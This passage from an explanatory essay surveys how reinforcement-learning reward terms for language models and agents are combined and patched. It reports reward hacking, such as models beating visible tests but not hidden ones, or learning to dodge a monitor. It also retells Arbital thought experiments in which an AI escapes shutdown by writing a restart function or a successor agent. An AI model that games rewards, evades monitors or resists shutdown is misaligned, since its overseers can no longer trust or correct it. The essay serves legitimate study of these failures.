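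V4 also combines its goals differently. Earlier models went through a stage of reinforcement learning on all kinds of task at once. DeepSeek replaced that stage with distillation. It trains more than ten specialists, then trains one final model to match their word probabilities on text that the final model writes. The loss is a weighted sum of KL terms, one for each specialist. The developers therefore don't have to put every reward into one formula, and DeepSeek says that the method avoids the drop in performance common in mixed training. But each specialist still has its own reward, and the developers still have to choose each specialist's weight in the sum.

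*GLM-5* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai combined three kinds of reward in the same training stage because each has a weakness. Rules are precise but cover only what a developer can express as a rule. Learned reward models that output a score are efficient and consistent, but a policy can exploit their tendency to reward superficial patterns. Language models acting as judges are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more when they grade the same answer again. Z.ai uses the combination to train for correctness, a natural and empathetic manner, and quality on particular tasks such as translation or role-playing. It treats correctness as a precondition for the other two, since a polished answer containing a false claim can mislead more effectively than a clumsy one.

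Z.ai also removed a term, dropping the KL penalty from reasoning training to speed up improvement. DeepSeek similarly found in V3.2 that mathematics could benefit from a weak KL penalty or none, while other domains needed different strengths.

Two further corrections in GLM-5 were made outside the reward. The developers had noticed that training on model-written answers led to verbose and formulaic prose, so they added answers by skilled human writers as examples of style. They also found that each stage of training eroded abilities from earlier stages, so they added a final round of distillation, with the models from those earlier stages as teachers. Four years earlier, InstructGPT's developers had addressed the same kind of loss by adding a term to the objective.

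### How rubrics make new terms cheap

Adding a term to a hand-written reward requires writing code that measures something, and changing what a reward model prefers requires collecting judgements. With a rubric, a developer only has to write a sentence, and a language model does the measuring.

*Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026) trains a model to write long texts section by section. A judge model scores each section from 0 to 5 on instruction following, coherence and relevance, and the reward is the average of the three scores. A developer who wanted less repetition could easily add a fourth criterion to the judge's prompt, but this would also reduce the weight of each existing criterion from a third to a quarter.

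Developers can also let a language model write the criteria. In *RankBuffer* (2026), a model receives each prompt with seven answers ranked from best to worst and writes three to five criteria for that prompt, each with a weight from 1 to 5. A program checks the number of criteria and their weights, and the rubrics then stay fixed during training. With 10,000 prompts, this would produce 30,000 to 50,000 weighted criteria before training begins. DeepSeek-V3.2 also gives each general prompt its own rubric. Counting the terms in such an objective makes little sense, and no developer is likely to read them all.

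Because criteria are so easy to write, developers' effort shifts to checking what they reward together. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines a model trained on rubrics to answer research questions. Its coverage of the expected content rose from 51.8 to 62.9, and one judge model preferred its answers to the untrained model's in 262 of 300 pairs. But only 0 to 1 per cent of the answers that judge preferred passed a test for redundancy, compared with 35 to 42 per cent for the untrained model. A second judge model did not rate the extra content as worth the extra length. A criterion against redundancy seems an obvious next addition, but its weight would depend on which judge the developers trusted.

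*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) found the opposite fault with a reward for factual support. In early runs with one model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps, because shorter answers contain fewer unsupported claims. The developers added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. They also compared several rewards on a second model. Rewarding only factual support improved it fastest, but the answers covered no more of the rubric than before training, and sometimes less. Rewarding only rubric coverage raised coverage sharply, but factual support collapsed. Combining the two gave slower gains in factual support and kept coverage closer to its original level, because each term limited a fault that the other encouraged.

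Some methods need extra terms to control the rubric itself. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) has a model write its own criteria before it answers, and part of its reward depends on meeting them. The model can easily earn that part by writing a few trivial criteria. The method therefore keeps a second reward based on an independent rubric and adds a format reward to discourage rubrics that are too thin or repetitive.

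*RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) adds a reward term to keep rubrics from growing. It trains a model to write criteria from which a judge can recover a known human preference between two answers. A list of criteria earns 1 point if the judge recovers the preference and loses 1 if not. The shortest successful list earns an extra 0.1, but only if the successful lists average at least five criteria. The developers added this condition because they did not want to reward rubrics for becoming too short. For example, if three lists succeed with five, seven and nine criteria, they average seven, so the list of five gets the bonus. If they have three, four and five criteria, none gets it.

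### Penalties for agents

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands on a computer. It may take dozens of turns before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. A reward for the final result doesn't measure how the agent behaves along the way, so developers often add penalties for individual turns.

Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, trained agents to fix faults in software. The outcome reward is 1 if the repaired program passes every required test and 0 otherwise. The tests check both that the fault is gone and that nothing else has broken. Two penalties then apply to each turn, and a cap limits their sum:

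c = clip(c_length + c_tool, −0.25, 0.25)

The tool penalty is −0.5 when the agent makes an invalid call or a command fails in one of several listed ways. The length penalty reaches −0.5 when the agent writes more than 2,048 tokens in the turn, and a cap limits the total over the whole attempt. The last turn that counts in training has no length penalty. The clip function limits the sum to the stated range, and the training program adds the result to the advantage of every token in that turn. A separate penalty covers the whole attempt if the agent's text contains certain messages rejecting a command.

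The cap changes both the size of the penalties and how they combine. A tool error alone has a penalty of −0.5, but the cap limits it to −0.25 per token. An error in a turn that is also far too long brings the total to −1, which the cap again limits to −0.25, so the length penalty adds nothing once a turn contains a tool error. The upper limit of 0.25 has no effect because neither penalty can be positive. A reader therefore can't work out the actual penalties from the two values of −0.5 alone.

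Ruan and colleagues ran versions of the method without the length penalty, without the tool penalty and without either. They measured success by the tests alone, so that removing a penalty could not in itself raise a version's score. The complete method solved more training tasks than the baselines, but it also differed from them in how it calculated advantages and limited updates. In discussing the results, they do not say how much either penalty contributed.

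Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, make a clearer case for penalizing conduct. They consider agents that call companies on a customer's behalf. Such an agent might settle a billing dispute by calling outside business hours or skipping a required identity check, and it would still receive the full reward if only the outcome counted. Their method keeps the outcome reward, adds a penalty each time a rule-checking program detects a forbidden action, and gives a small credit for doing what the rule requires, such as completing the identity check first.

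They tested a version of this on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, with penalties for destructive actions such as deleting a database. Violations fell from 3.71 per attempt to 0.66. The success rate was 9.7 per cent with the penalties and 12.2 per cent without, a difference well within the variation between runs. The small model rarely solved these tasks either way, so this result is little guide to how much the penalties would reduce a capable agent's success. In simpler simulated tasks, where agents often succeeded, the full method kept success high and brought violations close to zero.

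The penalties also let the policy learn when every attempt fails. Without them, if four attempts all score 0 for the outcome, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing. Suppose one attempt deletes a file it should have kept and loses 0.4 points. The average score is then −0.1, and subtracting the average score from each score gives that attempt an advantage of −0.3 and the other three +0.1. This trains the policy to avoid deleting files, but not to do the task.

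Such penalties carry the same risk as a heavy collision penalty in driving. When Li and Shi trained agents on penalties with no outcome reward, success fell to zero in every run, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. They therefore advise penalising only specific actions that a program can identify, and never a lack of progress, since an agent can avoid every unproductive step by taking no steps. Adding only the penalty to an outcome reward was unreliable in their tests. To get both success and good conduct consistently, they also needed the matching credits, some demonstrations of correct behaviour and a gradual reduction of the added terms.

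### What the reports test, and what they leave out

Developers usually explain why they added a component, but less often show what happens without it. The last column below covers the tests each report describes in its account of training.

| Report | Component | Failure or need it addresses | Test of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Loss on original training text | Lower scores on older language tests | Yes; scores drop further without it |
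| *DeepSeek-R1* | Format reward | Reasoning hard to separate from the answer | None |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Language-consistency reward | Reasoning in mixed languages | Yes, on a small model; coding slightly better without it |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Helpfulness and safety reward models | General requests have no checkable answer | None; one run shows harm from the helpfulness model |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Length penalty | Cost and delay of long reasoning | Partial; a variant with a weaker penalty also differs in other ways |
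| *DeepSeek-V4* | Length penalty for each mode | Different tasks need different amounts of reasoning | None |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Judge model with rubrics | Older reward models need many human judgements | None |
| *GLM-5* | Rules, reward models and judge models together | Each has a weakness that the others offset | None |
| Ruan and colleagues | Tool and length penalties | Failed commands and overlong turns | Yes, separately and together; the effect of each goes unstated |
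| Li and Shi | Penalties and credits for conduct | Breaking rules on the way to a result | Yes; many more violations without them |

Repeating a full training run to check one term would be expensive, so the clearest tests concern small models or small additions. The largest objectives therefore have the least evidence for their individual parts.

All the large recent models in the table come from companies that release their models' weights. Companies with closed models do not publish full lists of reward terms. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic ChatGPT update mentions many reward signals but does not list them or say how much each one counted. Outsiders learned of the signal that favoured goblins only because the company investigated the result.

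Even an open report describes the objective of one finished model. It may omit terms that the developers tried and dropped, and it rarely records when they added the ones they kept. DeepSeek's series of reports comes closest to a history, but it has gaps. The format reward appears in R1 but not in V3.2's short list of rewards for reasoning. DeepSeek may have removed it, merged it into the outcome check, or thought it too routine to mention.

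## Why fixing one exploit can leave another

Randløv and Alstrøm stopped their bicycle from circling by penalising it for heading away from the goal. They could instead have penalised circling, for example by subtracting points for every full turn in one direction. A figure of eight would have avoided that penalty, because its two loops turn opposite ways, and it would still have earned points on every stretch that led toward the goal. Penalising figures of eight as well would have left other closed routes that earned points. The penalty for retreat worked against all these routes because it meant that returning to the same place no longer gained points overall.

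### Near neighbours of a blocked behaviour

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the term "nearest unblocked strategy" for behaviour like the figure of eight. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes the general case. When a designer adds a penalty meant to cover the highest-scoring behaviour, the new highest-scoring behaviour may be whatever is most like the old one without triggering the penalty.

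The entry illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, its best plan is to give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points for that. Its best plan is then to give them cocaine, and later a new drug that isn't on any list of banned substances. The programmers penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, and the AI plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, then to advertise heroin to volunteers. After they penalise that too, the AI goes back to helping with the garbage, and the problem seems solved. Later it becomes able to alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates, and by then the programmers can no longer edit its goal.

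The story is a thought experiment, so it isn't evidence of how trained systems behave. But the entry lists three conditions under which the pattern should appear. The system must be searching for actions that produce a certain result, so that a similar action can replace a blocked one. There must be too many possible actions for the designer to check all those similar to the blocked one. And the designer must lack an exact definition of what they want.

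Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition because it has only nine squares. A designer who forbids the centre can check that no other square serves the same purpose. Chess has too many positions to check, but its rules define a win exactly, so nobody has to keep patching a chess program's definition of winning. A chat assistant meets all three conditions fairly well. For instance, if its developers penalise behaviour that a monitor detects, training can teach the assistant to do the same thing in a form the monitor misses.

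In the comments on the entry, a reader addressed as Paul agrees with the reasoning but doubts that it matters much. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build an advanced AI to maximise something and then exclude bad solutions with an improvised penalty, because the approach "looks totally doomed". Developers of present systems do build rewards of roughly this shape, such as an accuracy score with a length penalty, though they do not optimise them to the maximum.

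Arbital's *Patch resistance* describes a problem as patch-resistant if most simple fixes would make it reappear somewhere else, though it may still have a solution. A problem can resist patches because the unwanted strategy, such as avoiding being switched off, helps with almost any goal. In the entry's example, designers subtract a million points if an AI disables its shutdown function. The AI leaves that function alone but writes another that restarts the AI after a shutdown. When the designers penalise running after a shutdown, the AI builds a separate agent to continue its work.

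The other source is the complexity of what people value, which a simple description tends to miss. The entry compares this with early attempts to program reasoning about burglar alarms. An alarm suggests a burglar, unless there has just been an earthquake. Researchers who wrote such exceptions into formal logic kept needing more, until causal models gave them a compact way to represent how burglars and earthquakes both set off alarms. On this view, a growing list of exceptions may mean the objective lacks a structure that would make them unnecessary. Yudkowsky worries that human values have no such compact structure.

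### Attributes the reward leaves out

A designer can lose something valuable even if the system finds no clever loophole. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about L attributes of the world and gives a machine a proxy that mentions only some of them. They assume the following:

- The person's utility, a number for how good a state of the world is, varies continuously and rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.
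- A shared limit determines which states are possible. Formally, a state s is possible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and rises with every attribute, so more of one attribute leaves less room for the others.
- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The proxy is continuous and rises with every attribute it mentions.
- The machine changes the world gradually, through possible states only, and in the end pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

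If this process settles in a final state, every attribute not included in the proxy is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, making room to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy's value, so the state could not have been final.

An attribute at its minimum may do little harm, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a second theorem about when the harm is severe. It concerns the set of possible states with utility of at least u. Loosely speaking, this set is compact if a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. If the set is compact for every u, and even one unmentioned attribute has a low enough minimum, optimising the proxy brings utility down to any given u or below. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, there is an incomplete proxy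 that the machine can push to its limit while utility keeps returning to at least u.

For a small example, let the attributes be a, b and c, let utility be ln a + ln b + ln c, and let the three share a budget of 9. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each doubling of an attribute worth the same, so the first units matter most. None of the three can fall below a fixed floor. (The example fits the theorem if ln a, ln b and ln c are treated as the attributes.)

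| What the reward includes | Final a, b, c with a floor of 0.01 | Utility, floor 1 | Utility, floor 0.01 | Utility, floor 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln a | 8.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.9 | −7.0 | −16.2 |
| ln a + ln b | 4.495, 4.495, 0.01 | 2.8 | −1.6 | −6.2 |
| ln a + ln b + ln c | 3, 3, 3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

With a floor of 0.01, adding b to the reward raises utility from −7.0 to −1.6 but leaves c at its floor. The loss from omitting c grows without bound as the floor approaches zero. With a floor of 1, the reward that omits c does nearly as well as the complete one. So the loss from omitting an attribute depends heavily on how low that attribute can fall, which a designer cannot learn from the reward itself.

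Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a content recommender. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, which compete for users' attention and for space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. Utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. In the model, the same happens for every other pair they could have chosen.

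### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result depends on a shared limit and on how utility responds to it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask more generally whether a designer can leave something out of a reward and still be sure that raising that reward never makes matters worse. They call a proxy reward hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Training could then move from the better policy to the worse one while the proxy rises.

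Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. If the proxy instead gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom, it still ignores the kitchen, but it is not hackable, because whenever it scores one set of cleaned rooms above another, the higher-scoring set is worth at least as much to the owner. If the robot can only clean a room or leave it, adding one term to the attic-only reward therefore makes it unhackable, even though the reward is still incomplete.

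That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and kitchen, and cleans the bedroom 99 per cent of the time. It scores 1.99 on the two-room proxy and is worth 2.99 to the owner. Another policy always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen. It scores slightly higher on the proxy, at 2, but is worth only 2 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that proxies are normally hackable in any environment with finitely many states and actions. If policies may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that score close to the best possible does not change this. For a finite set of policies, however, there is always a useful proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward.

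A patched reward therefore remains hackable unless the patch makes it rank policies exactly right, which no practical patch is likely to do. But Skalse and colleagues stress that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they call their own definition arguably too strict, because a single pair of policies in the wrong order makes a reward hackable, even if training would never reach them. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward wrongly ranks a policy that washes the dishes above one that solves climate change but leaves them dirty, yet nobody expects the robot to discover how to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

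*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as occurring when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. A patch can satisfy it and still leave many policies in the wrong order, as long as the trained policy's true reward is at least as high as the base policy's.

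### What more capable systems do with a flawed reward

Arbital's entry on patch resistance predicts that anything designers had to patch until it worked will probably break when the system becomes much more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of a related claim in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then varied the capability of the policies they trained on these rewards, without patching the rewards. The largest neural networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

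With five of the nine rewards, larger policies did worse on the true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden and came with a change in behaviour. One traffic reward was based on average speed, although the real aim was short journeys. Smaller policies merged the cars they controlled onto a highway, which slowed the traffic a little, while larger policies stopped those cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but average journey time also rose because the cars on the ramp never finished their journeys. Someone who had tested this reward only with small policies would have had little reason to patch it.

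Pan and colleagues also varied capability by changing the training time and how finely the policy could control its actions. In Riverraid, a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement improved the true score early in training but harmed it later. In the traffic task, giving the policy finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. Most of the proxies correlated positively with the true reward, so a designer could not have relied on correlation to find the flaw.

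The other four rewards did not produce the effect as policies grew. In one Riverraid variant, which rewarded the plane for surviving with as little shooting as possible, larger policies also scored more points in the ordinary game. One of the five failures is also debatable. In the insulin task, the proxy measured the patient's health risk, and Pan and colleagues treated treatment cost as the true reward. Larger policies reduced the risk but used more insulin, and some patients would consider the lower risk worth the extra cost.

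More recent evidence on language models only partly fits this pattern. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents long programming tasks with visible tests, then checks their programs with hidden tests. It measures reward hacking by the gap between the two scores. Weak and strong models both pass nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models do better on the hidden ones, so the gap tends to shrink as ability rises, though it does not reach zero for any model.

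The two studies measure different things. Pan and colleagues trained policies of different sizes on the same flawed reward, while *SpecBench* compares finished models that also differ in how their developers trained them, and ranks their ability by MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The tasks also differ. Holding a car on the ramp raises average speed directly at the expense of its passengers' journey time, whereas a well-built program passes both visible and hidden tests, so a capable programmer can improve on both at once. But an agent can pass the visible tests without the extra care needed to pass the hidden ones, and earns no credit on the visible tests for taking it.

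*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language-model agents in AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated environments built to expose unsafe behaviour, and finds that reinforcement learning does not correct their reward hacking. The paper attributes this to optimising proxies with capable models, and suggests that better exploration, or better ways to identify which action earned a reward, may not be enough to solve it. Together with *SpecBench*, it supports the view that capability alone does not remove reward hacking, though neither result shows that hacking must get worse as models improve.

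### Additions that leave the best policy unchanged

One kind of term comes with a proof that it does no harm at the optimum. Ng, Harada and Russell, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), studied extra rewards that guide a policy while it learns, like the bicycle's points for approaching its goal. They showed that such a reward leaves the best policies unchanged if it has this form:

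F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before an action, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor. The potential Φ can be any function that assigns each state a number. For the bicycle, it could be minus the distance to the goal, so it rises as the bicycle gets closer. F then adds reward when the bicycle moves toward the goal and subtracts it when the bicycle moves away.

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted shaping rewards over a run that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on to s_T:

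[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential is zero wherever a run ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. In an endless task with discounting, the last term shrinks to zero as long as the potential is bounded. The policy does not affect the starting state, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and their order stays the same. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides with the same title, points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

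Klassen's slides include a simple version of the bicycle's problem. Each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. A step forward and a step back therefore lose 2 points in total. If the designer adds 3 points for each forward step, the same pair of steps earns 1 point, and the bicycle can repeat it forever. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each forward step, the step back loses those 3 points, and without discounting the pair still loses 2 points.

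Adding two terms of this form gives another term of the same form:

F₁ + F₂ = γ[Φ₁(s′) + Φ₂(s′)] − [Φ₁(s) + Φ₂(s)]

A weighted sum of potentials is itself a potential, so a designer can add ten potential-based terms, change their weights or remove them all without changing which policies are best. The terms therefore cannot conflict at the optimum. They can still affect how quickly a policy learns, and training that stops early may end with a different policy. Ng, Harada and Russell report that well-chosen potentials can greatly shorten training. They also prove that no other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling the original, preserves the best policies in every environment.

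The same property makes potentials useless for most patches. A designer usually adds a patch because an unwanted policy scores highest under the current reward, and the patch has to make a different policy score higher. A potential-based term shifts every policy's score equally, so the unwanted policy still scores highest. CARLA's sidewalk term has this problem because it gives back its penalty when the car leaves the sidewalk. To discourage driving on the sidewalk, the reward has to penalize the time or distance spent there, and such a penalty does not have the potential form.

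The same happens with the chat assistant's length penalty. A designer could set the potential to −0.001 for each word written so far, but the potential would have to return to zero when the answer ends. With no discounting, that return would cancel the whole penalty, and long and short answers would score as they did without it.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which applies potential-based shaping to robots learning to walk, describes a choice between two kinds of shaping term. An ordinary term rewards the robot at every moment for the current value of some measure, such as how closely it follows a desired speed. A potential-based term rewards only improvement in that measure. Designers who want the robot to follow the speed for its own sake need the ordinary term and have to accept that it changes the task.

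The bicycle's penalty for retreat was an exception among patches because the task, riding to the goal, was right and the fault lay in the reward that guided the bicycle there. Penalizing retreat turned a one-sided bonus into something close to potential-based shaping. Designers can make this kind of repair when they know a shaping term is at fault, which is one reason Knox and colleagues advise keeping shaping separate from the true reward.

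### When a patch is enough

Training often stops well before the point the pessimistic argument assumes, where optimisation has used every opportunity to raise the proxy. In the example with a budget of 9, suppose a starts at 1 and b and c at 4, which gives a utility of 2.8. The reward includes only a, and training raises a by taking equal amounts from b and c. Utility climbs to its maximum of 3.3 when all three reach 3, then falls, but it does not drop below its starting level until a passes about 5.6. A reward that includes only one of the three terms is therefore good enough if training stops before then, and by the standard of *Correlated Proxies* no hacking would have occurred.

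Developers already limit optimisation in several ways. The KL penalty keeps a language model close to its starting point, and DeepSeek used its preference rewards for only the last 400 steps of a training stage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work among several that discuss limiting optimisation to reduce the risk from a wrong objective. It is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy keeps rising after utility has begun to fall. In the example, the reward doesn't show when a passes 3.

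The argument also requires a trade-off between the attributes. If b and c do not compete with a, lowering them does not help a machine raise a. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a machine can safely raise a proxy if it keeps every unmentioned attribute at its present level and the proxy matches the person's utility on the other attributes. They add that this is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list of what to protect.

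Their model even supports a form of repeated patching. At regular intervals, the person checks the state of the world and gives the machine a new proxy containing the attributes that currently matter most, relative to how much of the shared limit they use. Each round improves matters if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the next revision to arrive in time. In the example, the person would reward attribute a at the start, when it is scarcest, and stop when all three attributes are equal. Each proxy replaces the last, so the list of rewarded attributes can stay the same length.

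This differs from the usual practice of keeping old terms and adding new ones. It is also demanding, because the person has to notice a decline in attributes that the reward does not measure. Developers who retrain a reward model to correct exploits face a similar limit, because they can only correct the ones they have noticed.

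## How added terms change the effect of existing ones

A designer who adds a reward term usually leaves the old terms and their weights alone, but the new term can still change how the old ones affect the policy. This is called an interaction effect. The chat assistant's length penalty caused one, because correctness was still worth one point, but the correct answer with the warning was no longer reinforced as strongly as the short one.

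An added term can change the effect of existing ones through the objective or through the training algorithm. In the objective, it can change which policy earns the highest total reward, so that even perfect training would produce a different policy. The algorithm can also lose or distort information when it turns rewards into advantages. Better normalisation (the subtracting and dividing that produces an advantage) can fix that problem, but it cannot resolve a conflict between terms in the objective.

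### Giving up one term to gain on another

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes step by step how a weighted sum went wrong. Verma trained a four-billion-parameter language model to answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. His report covers only his own small-scale runs, and he labels some of the evidence unfinished.

At first he rewarded only correct answers. The agent improved, then levelled off below a smaller published agent, and it often answered from memory when it should have searched. Verma changed the correctness reward to F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how much an answer overlaps with the reference answer, and added four terms for conduct:

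R = F1 + w₁ · grounding − w₂ · cost − w₃ · redundancy − w₄ · invalid actions

Grounding measures how much the agent's retrieved passages support the wording of its answer. The three penalties are for the number of searches, near-duplicate searches and malformed commands.

At step 500, the agent answered about 26.8 per cent of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, its training reward had risen to about 0.5 and its grounding score to about 88 per cent, but it answered only about 19.9 per cent of the questions exactly right. The run broke down at step 1,302, with outputs so long that the length limit cut them off. Verma doubled the limit, and the run broke down again at step 1,416.

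Verma blames the structure of the sum, which rewards conduct whether or not the answer is right. Suppose the agent can earn up to 0.6 points for grounding. A half-right answer with full marks for grounding then scores 1.1, while a perfect answer with none scores 1. Verma writes that the agent learned to search a lot, but his table shows only about one search per question at step 1,000. A penalty on searches would encourage the agent to search that little, and one search is often too few. In a separate run, allowing the agent four turns raised its accuracy by about 15 percentage points on questions that need several facts.

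Verma argues that changing the weights would only replace one problem with another. Smaller weights would limit how much correctness the agent could give up for a higher total reward, but they would also weaken the terms he had added to make it search.

### Paying for conduct only when the answer is right

Verma's solution was to make the conduct terms depend on correctness:

R = F1 + g · A, with g = F1 / (1 + e^−F1)

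A is the sum of the four conduct terms, and g is a gate that determines how much of that sum counts. The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and about 0.73 when F1 is 1. The half-right, well-grounded answer now scores about 0.69, well below the 1 point for the perfect answer. (Llama 2's developers avoided such a sum altogether by switching between two reward models' scores.)

Verma reports that the gate ended the reward hacking, but his evidence for the size of the improvement is weaker. In one table he describes the ungated version as surviving but doing worse, while elsewhere he says it collapsed. Two evaluations of his best agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged about 30.8 and 23.1 per cent, and he has not worked out why they differ.

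The gate also allows a less accurate answer to score higher overall if it earns more for conduct. An answer with an F1 of 0.9 and 0 for conduct scores 0.9, while an answer with an F1 of 0.8 and 0.3 for conduct scores about 0.97.

Multiplying the penalties by the gate also means that when F1 is 0, the agent can repeat searches or send malformed commands without penalty. That may not matter much for a search agent, but it would matter for the penalties that Li and Shi put on destructive commands. If an agent deleted a database and then failed its task, the gate would cancel the penalty. Gating therefore suits bonuses for good conduct better than penalties for harm. It also requires the agent to succeed sometimes. Verma warns that on a task where F1 is almost always near zero, the gate blocks the conduct terms almost everywhere.

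In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler gate on mathematics. Their models earned one point for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. In training runs with a small model, the model was earning nearly all the length points after about 100 steps, while its correctness score dropped. For a larger model trained with GRPO, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to AIME problems by less than half a percentage point. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased that share.

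Liu and colleagues argue that a model learns to earn the length points first because being brief is easier than being right. The difference in expected rewards may be another reason. Suppose a model answers a hard problem correctly 40 per cent of the time when it writes at length and 10 per cent when it keeps within the limit. In the last column, only correct answers can earn the length point.

| Way of answering | Length weight 1 | Length weight 0.5 | Length weight 0.25 | Length weight 1, only if correct |
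|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, 40% correct | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Short, 10% correct | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

At a weight of 1, a short answer receives at least as much reward as a long one, even if shortening makes it certain to be wrong. At 0.5, this is still true unless shortening lowers accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. The best policy under the objective therefore writes short answers, whichever goal is easier to learn.

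Giving the length point only to correct answers reverses the preference on this problem. When Liu and colleagues made that change under GRPO, their larger model's AIME accuracy rose from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent, and the share of overlong answers rose from 2.1 to 29.2 per cent. A policy can still gain by giving up accuracy under this condition. If a long answer is right 90 per cent of the time and a short one 60 per cent, the short one earns 1.2 points on average and the long one 0.9. Liu and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they claim that the condition makes a model maximise the more important reward first.

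Removing another term can also change a penalty's effect. When Li and Shi trained agents on penalties alone, the agents became inactive and stopped completing tasks. But with the outcome reward in place on TerminalBench, agents trained with a penalty for harm took about 13 productive actions per attempt, compared with about 4 for agents trained on the outcome reward alone. Li and Shi caution that results without the outcome reward varied widely for larger models, and they claim only the general pattern.

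Added terms can also protect an existing one. Verma trained a version of his agent on F1 alone. It searched repeatedly without becoming more accurate, and he stopped the run at about step 600 after it collapsed. He suggests that training with the full reward lasted longer because the reward's terms do not all stop varying between answers at the same time. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single comparison and depends on how the algorithm combines the terms' variation.

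### A fixed amount of advantage

Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's total rewards, so its advantages have a standard deviation of 1 whenever those rewards vary, no matter how many terms the reward contains. A new term must therefore share this fixed spread with the existing terms.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, start from the formula for the variance of a sum:

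Var(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) = sum of Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ) over every i and j

Each r already includes its weight. The covariance of two terms is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls. A term's covariance with itself is its variance. For two terms, the formula gives Var(r₁) + Var(r₂) + 2Cov(r₁, r₂), so adding r₂ changes the number the algorithm divides r₁ by.

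Suppose the n terms are independent and each has variance σ². Their covariances are zero, the total variance is nσ², and the standard deviation is σ√n. Take an answer that is one σ above average on the original term and average on all the others. With the original term alone its advantage was 1, and with n terms it is 1/√n. If the terms are perfectly correlated, the total variance is n²σ², and the original term contributes only 1/n:

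| Number of terms | Original term's contribution, independent terms | Original term's contribution, perfectly correlated terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Perfectly correlated terms do less damage than the last column suggests, because they all push an answer in the same direction as the original term, and the answer's total advantage is still 1. Independent terms push in unrelated directions, which adds noise to the original term's signal.

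Conflicting terms have the opposite effect. If two terms have equal variance and a correlation of −0.9, their sum varies so little that normalising it more than doubles the contribution of each. Most of the time, these larger contributions cancel out.

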